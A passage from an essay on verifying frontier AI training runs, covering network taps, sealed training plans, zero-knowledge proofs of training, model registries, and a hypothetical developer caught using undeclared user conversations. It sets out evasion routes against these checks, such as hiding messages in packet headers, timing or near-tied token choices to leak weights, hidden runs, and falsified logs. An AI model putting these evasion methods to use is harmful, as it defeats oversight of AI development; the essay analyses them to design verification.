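The hashes resemble Punchscan receipts in that the developer cannot take them back. The developer fails the check if it can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash. If 3,000 random checks all succeed, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.1 percent of the recorded work is false, provided each check would have exposed a false record.

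A dishonest developer might smuggle out the results of a hidden job inside ordinary traffic. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues add a gateway that replaces the unused or arbitrary parts of each packet's header, the addressing information at its start. Some replacements must be random, with neither side able to choose them. Each side commits to a number, both open their commitments, and the gateway combines the two numbers, much like Blum's coin flip by telephone. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the developer can't signal through their timing.

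If a hash covers only a few packets, their contents are easy to guess. If each hash covered a single word fragment in a standard format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible fragments, compare the results, and read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues solve this by hashing more data together, for example 100 packets at a time.

The developer can also hide information in the model's answers. When a verifier repeating a computation has to tolerate small rounding differences, the developer can encode a message by choosing between almost equally likely words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out Llama 3.1's weights in less than two days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the developer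 controls every answer. Software that repeats calculations exactly could reduce the leak to almost nothing. A developer that instead faked hardware failures at the normal rate could send only about one kilobit a day.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a similar system that records commitments to encrypted traffic. The verifier picks random outputs and asks the developer to show that a permitted computation predicts them well. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message. The researchers have outlined a prototype but have not reported building one.

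### What taps cost and what they miss

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of traffic from 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They expect this to be less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost, and compression could reduce it.

Cankaya's estimates for the taps depend on where the taps are placed. The table shows the estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which cost about $9.3 billion.

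| Position of the taps | Share of data centre cost | Cost for Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | 0.01% | $0.9 million |
| Links to data storage | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million |
| Optical links between chips | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million |

The estimate for outside links covers materials only and allows for 100 times the expected traffic.

These cheaper taps suit a data centre that answers customers' questions, because every answer has to leave the building. Training produces much less outside traffic. About 60 terabytes of text would enter Heron's site before the run, and a finished model of 180 gigabytes would leave at the end. Taps at the edge could help date both transfers, but extra training on text already inside wouldn't add outside traffic. To detect it, the verifier would have to rerun parts of the training or place taps inside the cluster.

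Inside taps raise several engineering problems. A splitter takes some of the light out of a fibre, and engineers don't yet know whether the fastest links would still work with less light. Many chips in the same rack communicate over copper cables, which a simple splitter can't copy, so chip or cable makers would have to help. Google can join more than 9,000 chips in one pod, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place inside a pod without sending any traffic through a tap between pods. The traffic between chips is also too large to store in full, so the taps would have to record random samples.

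Cankaya also suggests filling a machine's unused memory with random data, then requesting random pieces of it under a deadline. Working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a fast disk takes several thousand, so a slow answer suggests that the data was stored elsewhere. If the memory is full, it has no room for a second model. Nobody has yet shown that this method can distinguish a server's memory from that of the server next to it.

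To confirm a training compute total, the verifier would have to compare the chips' full capacity with all the work that the taps and reruns account for. In June 2026, researchers were still working on a method for this and had not published it. Cankaya also considers a compute total too coarse for a treaty, because it shows little about whether a developer is obeying rules such as a ban on certain uses of AI. Cankaya wants evidence of each computation instead.

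### Hidden runs in known data centres

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect violations without the others. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The researchers expect taps and sensors to leave significant margins of error, and even a small margin at a large site can hide a lot of training.

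Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the verifier can account for 80 percent of their time, as in the honest version of the Llama example. The unexplained time is equivalent to 20,000 chips running continuously, enough to train another Llama 3.1 in about 55 days. If the verifier could account for 99 percent, the remaining 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI sees little economic reason to continue a run beyond nine months, which is slightly shorter. Accounting for 99 percent of chip time would therefore make a hidden run of that size unattractive at this site, but bills and power meters are far less accurate than that.

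Employees might notice what the instruments miss. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names 529 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest sending relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the verifier controls, so that the developer can't tell who reported something. There, employees could compare the company's declarations with what they know. But as AI does more of the work, fewer people will have to know about a run, which will make secrets easier to keep.

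### Hidden data centres

Taps and meters are useless at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for such sites by tracking chips, questioning suppliers and studying satellite images. A developer could build underground or underwater, but the unusual construction would involve more contractors who might reveal the site.

Chip tracking would have to be very thorough. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1, about 1 percent of the 1.5 million to 2 million that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024. If that many were missing from a registry, a developer could use them for a hidden run of the same size.

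A developer could also spread the chips over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are much smaller than Llama 3.1, but training larger ones this way would make satellite searches less useful, because no single building would need to look like a major data centre.

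Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident that no large undeclared runs are taking place. For now, they expect that determined states could get around the technical layers.

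## Checking without revealing trade secrets

To rerun a segment of Heron's training, a verifier needs the data, the code and the weights, which the developer most wants to keep from competitors. There are five ways to handle this, listed here from most to least revealing.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What it must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full opening to an auditor | Everything | The auditor's honesty and security | Risk of leaks |
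| Opening selected fields | Those fields | The hash function | Almost none |
| Tests at a secure site | The results of agreed tests | The site's hardware, software and guards | Building and guarding the site |
| Attested hardware | Which program ran, and its result | The chipmaker, and protection against tampering | Suitable chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That one stated claim is true | A public checking program and the cryptography | A great deal of computation |

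### Opening everything, or a few fields

An auditor with full access can run every check on data and compute, and repeating enough segments of training to catch a large deviation takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. However, the secrets the auditor holds could be stolen. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites a finding that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the world's most capable hackers. An auditor that works for several developers would hold all their secrets.

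Opening a single field avoids most of this, since the other fields stay closed. But a competitor can sometimes use two open fields to estimate a closed one. If the developer opens both the planned compute, 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the length of pre-training, 15 trillion tokens, a competitor can divide the first by six times the second and get 100 billion parameters, close to the true 90 billion.

The verifier can't compare an opened field with a sealed one. For example, a developer could seal a compute ceiling of 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP alongside a model size and token count that need 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer opened only the ceiling, the verifier would not see the mismatch.

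### A site that neither side controls

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. It would work like the trusted cluster that Shavit suggested, but the verifier could also bring its own tests.

Each side has to check that the other's contribution is harmless. A test program could hide stolen information in its answers, so the developer will want to read the code. The verifier will want to keep some test questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest making the infrastructure open to inspection and keeping only the test content secret. Limiting the output also helps. A verifier that ran 1,000 tests and received only "pass" or "fail" for each could extract at most 1,000 bits, which might reveal a few settings but not 180 gigabytes of weights.

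Physical measurements of a data center can also leak information. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it even when its memory is encrypted. Sensors that guard against tampering should therefore report only totals or averages.

The site would need a fair number of chips. Half an hour of Heron's training uses 2,048 chip-hours, so a site with 64 H100s would take at least 32 hours to repeat it, and almost six weeks to repeat 29 such segments. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to develop a realistic plan for such a site. They think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

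### Chips that vouch for their software

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while other software on the machine is running. Such a chip can also sign a hash of the program it has loaded, using a key the manufacturer built in, which is called attestation. Heron's developer could run an agreed checking program on its own machines, and the verifier would receive the result with the chip's signature.

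The signature identifies the program but not the data it processed. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that such hardware can't by itself settle a dispute about which data a developer used. The program therefore has to hash its input and compare the result with the sealed root.

The verifier also has to trust the chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a government can't be sure that a rival's chips contain no hidden functions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make such hardware, and expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. Harack and colleagues see more promise in simpler devices placed outside the AI chips. These can be made without the most advanced factories, and a focused effort might produce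 them within months.

### Proving a claim without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The prover's software translates the statement into equations, called constraints, in which the hidden values are the unknowns. It then produces a short proof that the prover knows values satisfying every constraint. Proving takes longer when there are more constraints, but checking the proof stays quick.

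This takes little computation for a small statement. Heron's developer could prove that the sealed model size, token count and counting rule imply a total no higher than the sealed ceiling, without opening any of them. Most of the computation would be recomputing about 60 blocks of SHA-256. That would take one GPU about half a second, at the 7,500 constraints per block and one million constraints a second per GPU that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. The proof would show that the plan is consistent, but not that the developer followed it.

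Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to extend such proofs to the training run itself. They add the declared limits to the hash that the developer publishes before training:

h = H( H(specification) ∥ R(starting weights) ∥ R(dataset) ∥ H(limits) )

Here R is a Merkle root and ∥ means joining values end to end. The limits are public. They can cap the total FLOP, the number of steps, or the share of the data that a public filter flags, and they can also ban reinforcement learning. The specification stays secret, but outsiders can still infer the model's number of layers and approximate size.

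### The first step

The developer could publish h and never train anything. In this scheme the auditor therefore picks the data for the first step once h is public, so the developer can't prepare that step in advance. The developer then proves three things about it:

- The items were in the sealed dataset at the positions the auditor chose.
- The step started from the sealed weights and followed the sealed specification.
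- The resulting weights are the first entry in the training log.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof. It shows that the developer has a working system that can carry out the plan, but provides no evidence about later steps.

### Later steps and the running total

During training, the developer adds the Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer to each entry in the log. These are large tables of numbers, mostly produced by multiplying other tables. When the auditor challenges a step, the check goes like this:

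1. The developer loads the weights from that step and repeats it on its own GPUs.
2. The auditor picks random entries in one of the resulting tables.
3. For each entry, the developer supplies the inputs and weights that produced it, and the checking program confirms that they belong under the published roots.
4. The program repeats the multiplications and additions in the declared order, including the chip's rounding, and compares the result with the published entry.

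The checking program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The auditor sees only the roots and a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

The developer has to keep the old weights or be able to recreate them exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing the weights from the last 100 steps. For Heron, these would take up 18 terabytes but cover only 18 minutes of training, so for most challenges the developer would have to replay training from a saved checkpoint.

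Each proof also carries a running total of compute:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP for step t, where F(t) ≤ sealed ceiling

Each step of Heron's pre-training takes 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total reaches 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after 500,000 steps. With a ceiling of 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for any step after about step 604,900. Heron's amendment of 12 March would therefore need a new sealed ceiling and a proof that the count continues from the old total.

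The counter calculates FLOP from the specification rather than measuring what the chips do. It misses steps the developer leaves out of the log, so the scheme relies on network taps to count steps independently. It also misses separate runs on other machines, and would cover synthetic text and repeated steps only if the specification included them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that checking a compute limit takes far fewer proofs than checking everything about a run. If the model is larger than declared, its weights don't fit the declared shape, and opening one position in the weight tree can reveal this. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it sealed, Q random checks of the logged input catch it with probability

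1 − α^(−Q)

If Heron's developer had sealed 15 trillion tokens and trained on 18 trillion, α would be 1.2, and 26 checks would detect the excess with 99 percent probability. This works only if the extra data was new. If the developer had trained on the sealed documents a second time, every check would pass, and only the number of training steps would reveal the extra training. The researchers estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run like Llama 3.1's.

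### What 4,605 samples can catch

By default, the auditor checks 4,605 entries in each table. If 1 percent of a table's entries are false, the chance that all 4,605 are genuine is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ = 10⁻²⁰·¹ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹

This matches the researchers' figure of about 10⁻²⁰, and 4,583 samples would have been enough. But the figure applies to one table, in a step the auditor has already chosen, when at least 1 percent of the table's entries are false. In their example for Llama 3.1, a table has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 34 million, so 1 percent is about 336,000. If the developer falsified only 1,000 entries, the auditor would have a 13 percent chance of finding any of them.

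For the whole run, the bigger risk is that the auditor samples none of the false steps. As noted earlier, if 1 percent of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 misses them all about 1 time in 23,000, a probability far higher than 10⁻²⁰. If only one step is false, the auditor will almost certainly miss it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the scheme "detection-grade".

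Their cost estimate also assumes much lighter checking than this. They estimate that proving one full step of Llama 3.1's training would cost about $14,000, so proving 1,000 steps would cost $14 million. Their suggested audit costs about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of a $100 million training budget. It covers only ten full steps, plus 10,000 checks of single operations and 600 checks of one or a few layers. Each step involves about 2,600 matrix multiplications. If 1 percent of the steps each contained one false multiplication, this audit would have only about a 17 percent chance of checking any of the false multiplications. It would be much more likely to catch a developer that had falsified whole steps.

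The $14,000 figure assumes a step of 2,048 tokens, while one of Heron's steps uses 30 million, almost 15,000 times as many. To calculate the change to a single weight, the training software adds up contributions from every token in the batch, so a proof for the full batch would be much longer. The auditor could instead check a random part of each batch, but this would give the developer another place to hide changes.

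### The slowdown and the 500,000-fold estimate

The researchers estimate that their scheme would slow training down by 2 to 10 percent, which would cost $2 million to $10 million for a run like Llama 3.1's. Most of this comes from making the chips repeat calculations exactly. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the slowdown grew with the length of the texts:

| Length of text | Time per step, ordinary | Time per step, exact | Slowdown |
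|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

The main cause is attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of Llama 3.1's training, so the highest figure is the most relevant. The researchers write that, for larger models, exact communication between chips that share a layer could add another 6 to 10 percent. They expect most of that delay to disappear because the chips can communicate while they calculate, but they haven't tested this on a full run.

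Hashing the intermediate results accounts for the rest of the overhead. The researchers expect optimised software to reduce this part to 0.5 to 1.5 percent. A simpler version would add 1.6 to 3.3 percent.

They contrast their estimate with an earlier one from Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 5 × 10⁵ times. That figure is for proving the training computation, whereas the 2 to 10 percent is the overhead of preparing for proofs that the auditor will request for only a few steps.

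The proofs still require far more computation than the training they check. An H100 can train Llama 3.1 on 2,048 tokens in about 12 seconds. By the researchers' figures, a proof for the same tokens takes seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about two million times as much GPU time, even though it checks only a sample of the entries. The scheme is feasible because the auditor asks for few of these proofs, but a small sample can miss small violations.

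### What nobody has demonstrated

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They list 13 open problems and single out three that could delay it:

- making attention exactly repeatable at little cost
- matching the data that network taps record to the tables in the training log
- proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight

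The third is the riskiest. According to the researchers, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Their first target is a model with one million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1. They say they would have to redesign the scheme if they hit a fundamental obstacle here.

The design also covers only the pre-training of models that use all their parameters for every token, at a single site. This excludes many frontier models:

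- For a mixture of experts, the log would have to record which parameters the model chose for each token, and the proofs would have to check those choices.
- For reinforcement learning, the proofs would have to cover the generation and scoring of the model's answers as well as the training.
- When several data centres share a run, different organisations may control the links between them, and the auditor may not be able to tap every link.

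The researchers describe all three as additions that wouldn't require a new design.

### What researchers have built so far

The existing proofs of training are for much smaller jobs. Most concern LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a complete LoRA step, including backpropagation. Generating the proof took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than four seconds. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The total for the larger model is about 800 seconds per step, so proving 1,000 steps one after another would take about nine days.

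Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step on 2,048 tokens. Their system combines the proofs for all the steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. It also ties the training to a sealed dataset and can enforce quotas on how much data the developer uses from each source. This is close to what someone verifying a data disclosure would want, but it only covers fine-tuning. Both systems replace floating-point numbers with a simpler format that suits the proofs, so they don't prove the exact calculation a GPU would normally perform.

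Proving the training of all of a model's weights is harder. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. They consider proving every step impractical for large language models, so they prove a property of the finished model instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could use this to look for signs that a model had memorised a particular document, without seeing the weights. But the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

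*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that combines both kinds of proof. The developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training. Auditors can later ask questions about the dataset and weights, and the developer answers with further proofs. For example, a publisher could find out how many of its articles were in the dataset without seeing anyone else's.

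Proofs that a model produced a given text have advanced much further, because they don't involve backpropagation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights. The company suggests it could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model normally.

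Solberg's system, Sable, took 92.5 seconds to prove that 4,096 tokens came from a 32-billion-parameter model, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they can leak information about the model, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

A verifier could use a system like FlashProve to confirm that the model customers use is the one in Heron's last sealed checkpoint. But both systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. Solberg found that Sable's converted model and the original had the same most likely token at 86.3 percent of positions. The developer would therefore have to serve the converted model to customers, and the seal would have to include the conversion program so that the verifier could connect that model to the original weights.

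## Opening rules and what to do about a mismatch

The checks in the last three sections work only if someone has the right to demand them. Heron's developer could seal its plan in January, keep a perfect log and then refuse to open either. A register therefore needs rules about who must file, who keeps the list, when a developer has to open an entry and what happens if the contents don't match a disclosure.

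### A registry proposed in 2024

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that national governments keep databases of frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration keeps lists of drugs and medical devices. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- the training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens
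- the model uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time
- training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and the model specialises in a high-risk subject such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has proved able to help with one

A government agency would run the registry. The researchers warn against outsourcing this work, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. Entries would be confidential, but anyone could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model. Businesses would have to check this before using a model, and developers that broke the rules would pay a share of their turnover in fines.

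Developers would register a model before releasing it, but not before training it. McKernon and colleagues argue that early figures are unreliable, because a developer doesn't yet know how much compute fine-tuning will take, and that registering every model would be a burden, because many never reach the public. They acknowledge that drug companies register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacturing, and they eventually want governments to see AI models during development.

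For a register of sealed plans, filing at release is too late, because by then the developer knows the result. Instead, the developer could file a sealed specification before the first training step and an ordinary entry before release, so that the regulator can compare the two. Because early figures are unreliable, the specification could give ceilings, and the developer could file amendments. Developers would still have to file for runs they later abandon, and the only way to reduce that burden is to exempt small runs.

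| Rule | Registry proposal | Register of sealed plans |
|---|---|---|
| First filing | Before public release | Before the first training step |
| Updates | Twice a year | Before each change takes effect |
| Accuracy of figures | Compute and parameters within 10%, tokens within 5% | Sealed text exact; a stated tolerance for each measurement |
| Held by | Government agency | Government agency, with outside witnesses |
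| Open to the public | Whether a model is registered | Commitments, dates and which checks are complete |

The difference in updates matters because Heron's whole run would fit between two half-yearly reports. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover activities planned for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought this would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little more about safety.

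### Which runs to include

Neither Heron nor Llama 3.1 would qualify for the 2024 registry. The researchers deliberately set its thresholds above the models of the time. A register meant to help enforce a legal threshold should start well below it, because the disputes will be about runs that come close. If developers had to file only for runs planned above 10²⁵ FLOP, Heron's developer, which planned 9.0 × 10²⁴ in January, would have sealed nothing. A filing threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ would have covered that run.

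Fixed thresholds cover more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes an alternative in which a regulator looks up the largest model at the start of each three-month period and covers any new model within a factor of ten of it. A developer could then know before training whether it had to file, but only if somebody had published the largest model's compute. Developers have become less willing to disclose that figure.

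Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for mandatory safety testing would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). A similar size threshold for filing would exempt universities and most start-ups. It would have to include the revenue and spending of parent companies and major partners, or a large developer could avoid filing by running its training through a small firm.

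### What happened when medicine required registration

Clinical trials show what can happen when people must register a plan but nobody routinely checks the results against it. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to register its outcomes, the things they will measure, such as deaths within a year, so that they can't measure many things and report only whichever came out well. With 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

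In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's published protocol or, if there was none, with its registry entry from before the trial began. Fifty-eight trials (87 percent) had discrepancies that needed correcting. The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 main outcomes and 450 of the 818 secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as additions. Changes that a paper openly declared counted as correct reporting, not as discrepancies.

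The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them. All five journals officially endorsed the reporting standard that the papers had broken.

An earlier review of 27 such studies, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found discrepancies in a main outcome in a median of 31 percent of trials. Eight of those studies examined the direction of the changes, and in half the trials the changes favoured statistically significant results.

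These studies don't show that registration is useless, because they have no comparison group of unregistered trials, and carelessness probably explains many of the discrepancies. The team could not have found the discrepancies without the dated entries. But each trial took between one and seven hours to check, and the journals had little reason to do that work or to welcome the results, since they had published the papers. A register of training runs would need a budget for comparing every disclosure with its sealed plan, and the body doing this should have no stake in the model.

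### When a developer has to open its seal

The other opening rules build on a fixed deadline. For example, the developer might have to open its specification to the regulator within 30 days of releasing the model or abandoning the run. The regulator also needs the right to ask for an earlier opening if something happens that the plan could explain, such as a serious incident, a revised compute figure, an employee's report or a publisher's canary turning up in the model.

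The regulator should check every specification, because there will be few of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and that each does so once or twice a year. If the regulator checked only one specification in four at random, a false one would escape three times out of four. Each log has hundreds of thousands of entries, so the regulator can check a random sample of them.

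The regulator should use a public source of randomness, as at Takoma Park, to select the entries it will check, on a date after the log closes. If it also wants to check other entries, it should record its reasons so that it can answer a developer that complains of harassment or a competitor that suspects favouritism.

Developers need to keep salts, logs and data for as long as anyone may ask for an opening. Keeping them for ten years after the model's release would match the EU's rule for documentation, with an extension for any run under investigation. Salts take up almost no space. One copy of Heron's 60 terabytes of text costs about €1,100 to store at the hard drive price Cankaya and colleagues assume, about €18 per terabyte. The rules should treat missing material as a failed opening unless the developer deleted it lawfully and recorded the deletion at the time.

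Choosing who keeps the register is also easier if it holds only commitments. In the 2024 proposal, the agency stores every developer's details, so a single break-in could expose them all, and outsiders have to trust that officials haven't altered an entry. With sealed entries, the agency can publish the whole list and let witnesses keep copies.

### Five explanations for a mismatch

A mismatch can have an innocent cause. The regulator should start with the explanations that are easiest to check, and give the developer a deadline to answer at each stage.

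| Explanation | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | Every other record agrees on a different figure | Correct the disclosure and keep the old version |
| Permitted amendment | The register has an amendment from before the first affected step | Link the disclosure to the amendment |
| Hardware noise | Reruns differ slightly, at scattered places and times | Record it; rerun more segments if there are too many |
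| Unsealed change | The log shows the change, but there is no amendment | Late amendment and a larger sample; a penalty for repeated or serious cases |
| False statement | Outside records or reruns contradict the log, or the log contradicts the disclosure | Public correction and a fine; for a false log, a full investigation |

Hardware noise can explain small differences in the weights, but not an extra dataset or a million extra chip-hours. The regulator also needs to know how much noise to expect. At the error rates that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, one of Heron's half-hour segments, which takes 2,048 chip-hours, would contain between 0.02 and 0.2 silent errors on average. If the regulator reran 29 segments and demanded exact matches, it should expect up to about six failures from an honest developer. It should ask for an explanation if six failures occurred in the same afternoon,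 but not if they were spread over the whole run.

Developers may also argue that an undeclared change made no difference. *COMPare* records a similar defence from journal editors, who judged that the papers accurately represented the intent of the protocols. The researchers replied that changes are allowed but must be declared. This is a good rule for training runs too, because a regulator can check whether an amendment exists far more easily than work out how a dataset affected a model.

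### Heron's missing amendment

Suppose that in July 2027 the regulator draws 300 of the 600,000 steps in Heron's pre-training log. For each step, the developer must show that all 30 shards of data belong to the datasets it sealed. This requires 9,000 short proofs, which total less than 7 megabytes, and no retraining. The proofs are valid for 297 steps, but for steps 541,212, 543,870 and 545,031, the log lists shards that are not in any sealed dataset.

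The developer first suggests that its software may have recorded the wrong shards. To test this, the regulator reruns the half-hour segment around step 543,870 twice, once with the shards in the log and once with the sealed data due at that point. Only the shards in the log reproduce the recorded checkpoint, so the log is right. The match also rules out hardware noise. The register's only amendment, from 12 March, extended the run but added no datasets.

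That leaves an unsealed change. The regulator orders the developer to open the surrounding entries and finds unlisted shards in all 6,000 steps from 540,001 to 546,000. The shards contain 180 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the run, and the developer used them over about 18 hours on 9 and 10 April. The text is conversations with users of an older model, data that the specification had explicitly excluded. The compute total is still correct because the conversations replaced other data.

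The public summary in June didn't mention conversations with users, although the log from April already recorded the shards. The summary was therefore false. The seal can't show whether the person who wrote the summary knew about the change. To find out, the regulator would need internal messages or interviews.

The developer should correct the summary and file a late amendment, and the regulator should draw another 300 steps from the rest of the log. If they are all clean, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the remaining steps have the same problem.

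The sample of 300 steps had a 95 percent chance of finding the conversations because the log was accurate. If the developer had logged the sealed shards while training on the conversations, the membership proofs would all have been valid. The regulator would have had to rerun parts of training to detect the change, and a sample of 29 segments would have had only about a 25 percent chance of including an affected one. The penalty for a false log therefore has to be at least four times the penalty for an unsealed change. Otherwise, a developer that had already broken its plan could lower its expected penalty by also falsifying the log.

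### Who could demand a filing in late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to request documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that these powers apply wherever a company is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

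The Commission could presumably use a document request to make a developer open a seal it had created voluntarily, but none of the powers described in these accounts would let it require a developer to create one. In the Heron case, it could fine the developer because the summary required by the Act was false, but not because the developer departed from a specification that has no legal status. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million.

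The AI Office also needs staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that describes the office's projected staff and budget as inadequate and recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the US government about "ongoing or planned activities" to develop models using more than 10²⁶ operations in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

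Trump's order of 2 June 2026 brought back some government review, but as a voluntary framework. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials decide which models to cover by testing how well they carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, developers may ask about models still under development. But a capability test can't determine before training who has to file a plan. It is unclear whether the government asks developers for anything else under the framework. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the government to publish it.

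Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would be binding. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, including publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed independent verifiers, who would be natural candidates to check sealed plans.

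Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to proposing a filing before training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. The essay outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a frontier model, and the government could block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Companies could submit a sealed specification with the assessment with little extra work. The embedded evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as employees, could watch the developer write its log.

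A seal would also help to check Amodei's claim in the essay that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. If the company had sealed a November start date and then an amendment moving it to January, outsiders could later confirm that the plan had changed. They would still need other evidence that no training took place in between.

As these sources describe them, neither the official measures nor Amodei's outline includes a sealed filing before training, and none of the sources mentions a developer that has made one. Marin's forecast of its model's loss is similar, but it was neither sealed nor a full plan. The closest academic proposal is *Certified Safe* (2024), which outlines an approval process for models planned to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The process has a separate phase before training, when a regulator could easily require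 a sealed filing.

A new US law may be delayed. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that the incoming Democratic Congress passes.

### Cost, leaks and false confidence

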